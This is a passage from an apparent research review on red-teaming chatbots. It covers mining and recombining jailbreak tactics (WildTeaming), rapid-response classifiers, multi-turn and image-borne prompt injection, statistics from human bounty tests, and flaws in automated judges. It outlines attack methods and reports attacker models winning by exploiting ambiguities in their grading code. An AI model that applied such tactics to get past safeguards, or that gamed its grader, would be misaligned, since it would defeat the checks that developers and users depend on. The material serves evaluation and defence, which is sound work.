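Developers can also collect tactics from people and have a machine turn them into many more attacks. In the text-classifier experiments by Sinha and colleagues, a generator needed about a thousand human attacks before its imitations were useful. Later methods for chatbots extract tactics from existing conversations or start from only a few examples.

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *WildTeaming at Scale*. Their method has three stages:

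1. A language model reads logs of real conversations with chatbots and identifies the tactics that users tried.
2. A program groups similar tactics, which gave about 5,700 clusters.
3. Another model combines several tactics and applies them to a new harmful request.

Combining tactics from 5,700 clusters allows about 16 million pairs. Jiang and colleagues used this method to build WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompts with suitable replies. Some prompts are plain and others use jailbreak tactics. Both groups include harmful requests as well as harmless ones, which discourage over-refusal.

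Models trained on this data became safer without a large increase in over-refusal or loss of general ability. The tests were static, but they included human-written jailbreaks, which makes them more relevant than tests using only machine attacks.

These attacks should reflect human habits better than attacks written by a model prompted from scratch. The users in the logs weren't following a researcher's instructions or competing for a prize. However, the method only recombines tactics that are already in the logs. In the three-family example, it would add family C to the training data only if somebody in the logs had already used it, and it would probably miss an attack like the one CAISI's experts built from software flaws.

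*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some new attacks will succeed. When the developer notices one, a language model writes many similar attacks, and the developer uses these to update the defence. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of doing this, and the most effective was to fine-tune a classifier that screens the user's input. With just one observed example of each attack strategy, this cut the success rate of attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of less familiar variants by a factor of more than 15.

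The drop from a 240-fold reduction to a 15-fold reduction gives some idea of how quickly the protection weakens as attacks move away from the example. A 15-fold reduction from one example is still impressive, and it would hinder people who copy a jailbreak from a website and change a few details. But the tests used automated attacks, and nobody kept trying to get past the updated classifier. The inventor of the original jailbreak might respond to a block by inventing another.

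Rapid response also depends on noticing the first successful attack. This is easier in a bounty, where people are paid to report what they find, than in ordinary use, where attackers have good reason to keep quiet. Sharma and colleagues recommend combining rapid response with classifiers and monitoring for new jailbreaks. The monitoring would supply the examples that rapid response needs.

### Where GPT-Red had less training

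GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, and Wallace and colleagues plan to expand all three. In its image tasks, GPT-Red used an image generator to put instructions into pictures that the defender would see while browsing or reading documents. Some conversation tasks let it build up to a harmful request over several messages.

Much of what human attackers do well falls into the last two gaps, as Li and colleagues showed with multi-turn jailbreaks. GPT-5.6's results on prompt injection are therefore weak evidence about its resistance to human jailbreaks.

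More training may help less with jailbreaks than it did with prompt injections, because no simple program can grade jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues score how close a reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. They reject attacks that contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. They also reject attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations. This second filter stops the attacker from winning with strange text that exploits the grader, but it may also exclude some jailbreaks that people use, since human attackers don't have to sound like ordinary users.

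Attackers can exploit even programs that check whether a model followed simple rules. OpenAI's attacker models often won by finding ambiguities in the instructions or the grading code, and a defender trained on such cases may learn more about the grader than about resisting people. Guo and colleagues suspect that training attackers and defenders together at larger scale may require rewards that a program can check, since otherwise both models' goals could drift away from actual robustness. If they are right, more compute for jailbreak training could raise the measured score without making the model much harder for people to break.

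## How much can a human red-team test prove?

Having people attack a model is the direct way to find out whether training has made it harder for people to beat. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some red-teaming aims only to show this and doesn't try to measure anything. Proving that a defence is strong is much harder, because if nobody succeeds, the attackers may have been too few or too hurried.

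Human tests are also scarce. Li and colleagues note that researchers outside industry rarely do large-scale human red-teaming because of the cost, and use automated benchmarks instead. Conclusions about human attackers therefore depend heavily on the few published human tests.

### How the set-up changes the result

The same defence can look strong or weak depending on how long people attack it, because a small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts. Persistence can also be mistaken for skill. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and sampled 50 replies to each at a high-randomness setting. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had a reported success rate of 88% on this model, although that comparison used a different judge. A fair test of skilled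 attackers should therefore check how often people would succeed by just repeating a plain request.

The result of a red-team test also depends on the attackers' skill and tools. Anthropic's two-stage classifier system looked strong in a large bounty program, but outside experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks. A test open to anyone who signs up mostly measures resistance to people with ordinary skill.

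Pay affects which attacks red-teamers look for. When Cunningham and colleagues revised their bounty to favour universal attacks, they cut the rewards for narrower ones and added 5% for each especially detailed answer. Under the old rules, a participant had more reason to report a narrow attack and move on. The same classifiers could appear to have many small weaknesses under one payment scheme and a few serious ones under another.

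Participants also received practice questions with the grading criteria, and the quality of their submissions improved. Withholding this feedback would probably have made the classifiers look stronger. But a real attacker doesn't get the grading criteria, so a test that provides them can make a defence look weaker than it would be in use.

The definition of success alone can determine a test's result. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's older classifiers when an attack had to get answers to more than five of eight questions, but only four of those attacks got answers to all eight. The test must also use questions that the model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that a published test treated as forbidden. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not in the other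 two. A model that answered those two would look less robust even though it had followed the policy.

A defence can resist human attackers by refusing many requests, as Anthropic's prototype did when it blocked 44% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues guarded against this when they compared their old classifiers with the exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the request. They set both to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so neither could gain much by refusing more.

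### A drop from 36.2% to 11.7%

In the live test by Guo and colleagues, people succeeded on 36.2% of 271 tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% of 265 tasks against the trained version. The difference is 24.5 percentage points. If every task is independent, its standard error is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

where *p* is a success rate and *n* a number of tasks. This comes to 3.5 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 18 to 31 points.

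But the tasks weren't independent, because all of them were done by just 127 people. Someone good at attacking these systems will tend to succeed on several tasks, so a second result from the same person adds less information than a result from somebody new. In the most extreme case, each worker would succeed on either all or none of their tasks against a given system. If all 127 had also contributed equally to both results, there would be only 127 independent observations per system, and the interval would widen to about 14 to 35 points.

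The interval probably widens by less than this. If the same people attacked both versions, differences in their skill would also partly cancel out. Calculating the widening properly would require each worker's results. Even the wider interval is far from zero, so the training almost certainly helped on these tasks. The interval doesn't cover other kinds of task, since the test used only 19.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that most safety tests are too small. Common collections have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% interval of 42% to 58% for the success rate. But they accept that a small test can be enough when the effect is large. The effect for GPT-5-Mini seems to be large enough.

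### No success among 183 people

The first bounty on Anthropic's classifiers had an estimated 183 active participants. None found a universal jailbreak, except in one report that relied on a software error. Suppose each participant independently had a probability *p* of finding one. The chance that nobody would is (1 − *p*)^183, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1.62%. The common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of people gives almost the same answer, 1.64%. So the test gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.6% on the share of such participants who would succeed. Counting the software-error report as a success raises the bound to about 2.6%.

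That is still a lot of people if a product has millions of users. In Anthropic's later public demonstration, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. If one person in 339 can find an attack, a group of 183 will miss it 58% of the time. So the two results are compatible, even before allowing for differences in the questions and classifiers.

The bound applies only to people like those who took part. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which studies an online game where players try to extract a password from a model, treats each player's session as a random draw from the attackers a defence faces. Anthropic's bound depends on a similar assumption. A criminal group with its own researchers isn't part of the population the bounty sampled, so the 1.6% can't be used to estimate its chances of success.

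The evidence is weaker than the total suggests, even for the specialists who did take part. If 18 of the 183 were specialists, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 15% for them.

It also treats someone who tried for an afternoon the same as someone who tried for weeks. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants worked 4,720 hours in total, an average of 26 hours per active participant. People who later found universal attacks on a system with the same two-classifier design reported taking 27 hours on average. Many participants in the first bounty may have stopped too early.

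### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

The old classifiers had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, so the rate per query was about 2.1 times as high for the old classifiers.

To see whether chance could produce this, assume that the two systems were equally vulnerable per query. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The probability that two or fewer did is

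0.755^15 + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755^14 + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755^13 ≈ 0.25

If the exchange classifier were no better than the old system, a gap at least this favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the data are compatible with anything from an exchange classifier twice as vulnerable as the old system to one far less vulnerable.

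More testing would have helped, but perhaps less than one would expect. If people had sent the exchange classifier 695,000 queries and found vulnerabilities at the same rate, the counts would have been about 13 and 6, and the corresponding probability would still have been 8%.

Combining the exchange classifier with its two successors, which also read replies together with requests, makes a stronger case. Together the three had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 4.5%. This is some evidence that the new design helped. However, the bounty's rules changed between the tests, and trying enough groupings of the data will eventually produce a low probability by chance.

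These calculations also assume that each vulnerability is a separate discovery. If one participant found several by varying a single idea, the evidence is weaker. The number of queries is also a biased measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using their access for something else. This would also have excluded any attacker skilled enough to stay below 5%.

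### Fresh attacks and replayed attacks

Most human tests use either new attacks or old ones, but OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) used both on the same model. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers. The researchers varied how long the model reasoned and did no adversarial training for the experiment, so the results are relevant to measuring robustness rather than training for it.

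The red-teamers tried to get replies that broke the rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism or self-harm. They attacked five levels of the model's thinking time in random order, without knowing which level they were attacking, until they had 20 successful prompts for each. The researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels, so they tested every level with 80 prompts that had succeeded on a different one.

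| Thinking time | Attempts per success, fresh attacks | Success rate of replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (shortest) | 11.0 | 36% |
| Level 2 | 16.8 | 30% |
| Level 3 | 15.6 | 21% |
| Level 4 | 15.9 | 20% |
| Level 5 (longest) | 22.6 | 19% |

Level 2 was the second hardest to beat with fresh attacks but the second easiest with replayed ones. Levels 3, 4 and 5 differ by only one or two of the 80 replayed prompts, so a developer who relied on replays would see little reason to use more than level 3. But with fresh attacks, people needed over 40% more attempts at level 5, the longest thinking time, than at level 3 or 4.

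Some of this disagreement could be noise. With only 20 successes per level, each average has a standard error of about a fifth of its value, so the fresh attacks can't reliably separate levels 2, 3 and 4. The gap between levels 1 and 5 is more convincing.

Between 64% and 81% of the replayed prompts failed when the same model thought for a different length of time. The change in thinking time may explain part of that, but a model's replies also vary, so a prompt that works once can fail on the next try even if nothing has changed. Zaremba and colleagues didn't replay the prompts at the thinking time where they had first worked, so we can't separate the two explanations.

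An attack prompt that worked once may fail when replayed on the same model, and a developer can easily mistake such failures for the effect of training. Suppose people collect prompts that each work 40% of the time, keeping every prompt after its first success. If the developer then trains the model and replays the prompts, about 60% will fail even if the training changed nothing. The developer could catch the mistake by also replaying the prompts on the original model.

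Fresh attacks avoid this problem and let attackers respond to the defence. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers, including people, defeated most of a set of published defences, many of which had strong reported results in static tests.

### Errors from automated grading

Human tests often rely on a model to grade the replies, and its mistakes can create an apparent difference between two systems. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which OpenAI's o1 seemed safer than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to the automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% and Claude 78.9%, and chance would produce a gap this large about 0.4% of the time. When people graded the replies, the figures were 92% and 90%, and chance would produce a gap that large 38% of the time. The judge had underrated both models, but Claude by much more. Beyer and colleagues had to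 estimate the automated scores from a published chart, but a small reading error wouldn't change the conclusion.

When two widely used judges were compared on more than five million replies, the attack success rates they gave differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

Repeated attempts increase the risk of a false success, because the judge could pass any failed attempt by mistake. People made an average of 33 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini before training and 52 after. If a judge wrongly passed 1% of failures, the chance of at least one false success would be 28% after 33 failed attempts and 41% after 52, so the trained model could look worse just because people kept trying for longer. Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by designing tasks that a short program could grade.

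The machine attacks also add noise. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the string-search attack, against one Llama model with several reasonable versions of the software and settings. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85% when they included the model's usual system message, and fell to 47% when they left it out. A difference between human and machine attackers could come from details like these.

### A test that would isolate transfer

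To find out whether robustness learned from machine attacks transfers to people, researchers would need to compare how much the same training helps against each kind of attacker. A clean version could go like this:

1. Make two copies of one chatbot. Give both the same amount of training on the same tasks, but include machine-written attacks for only one. The other is the untrained control, in the sense that it has had no adversarial training.
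2. Match their over-refusal. For a safeguard classifier, this means adjusting the blocking threshold. A chatbot has no such threshold, so the researchers could save several versions during training and choose two that refuse about the same share of harmless requests.
3. Give people and attacker models the same tasks against both copies. Let both kinds of attacker see the replies and revise. Assign people at random and don't tell them which copy they face.
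4. Allow the same number of attempts per task, perhaps 50, and record all of them. Keep the pay and time limits the same for both copies.
5. Grade every reply by the same rule, and have people check at least 100 replies from each of the four combinations of attacker and copy.

The machine attacks should come from both the attacker model used in training and one that was not. The first measures how much robustness there was to transfer, and the second checks whether the defence works beyond the attacker it was trained on. Beyer and colleagues suggest that R2D2, the model trained on GCG strings, benefited from overlap between its training and the attacks used to test it. Other attacks that aimed for the same target phrases as its training did relatively badly against it, while PAIR, which relies on those phrases less, still worked.

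The main comparison is between the two copies, with the attacker held constant, so people and machines don't have to be evenly matched. Equal attempts won't make them equal in every way, since a program can make its 50 attempts in minutes, but recording every attempt lets readers compare them after 1, 10 or 50 tries. If the researchers recruit specialists, they should report the specialists' results separately, because a low average can hide a high success rate among a few experts.

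The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose human success falls from 40% of tasks to 20%, and machine success from 60% to 10%. With 300 independent tasks for each kind of attacker on each copy, the 95% intervals for the share of successes removed would be about 35% to 62% for people and 76% to 88% for machines. That would be good evidence that the robustness transferred only partly. With 50 tasks each, the intervals would be about 4% to 74% and 61% to 93%, which overlap too much to support that conclusion.

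The human half of the larger test would take 600 tasks, only slightly more than the 536 in the results Guo and colleagues published for the two versions of GPT-5-Mini without the monitor. They could have supplied most of the missing data by also running attacker models on the same tasks against both versions.
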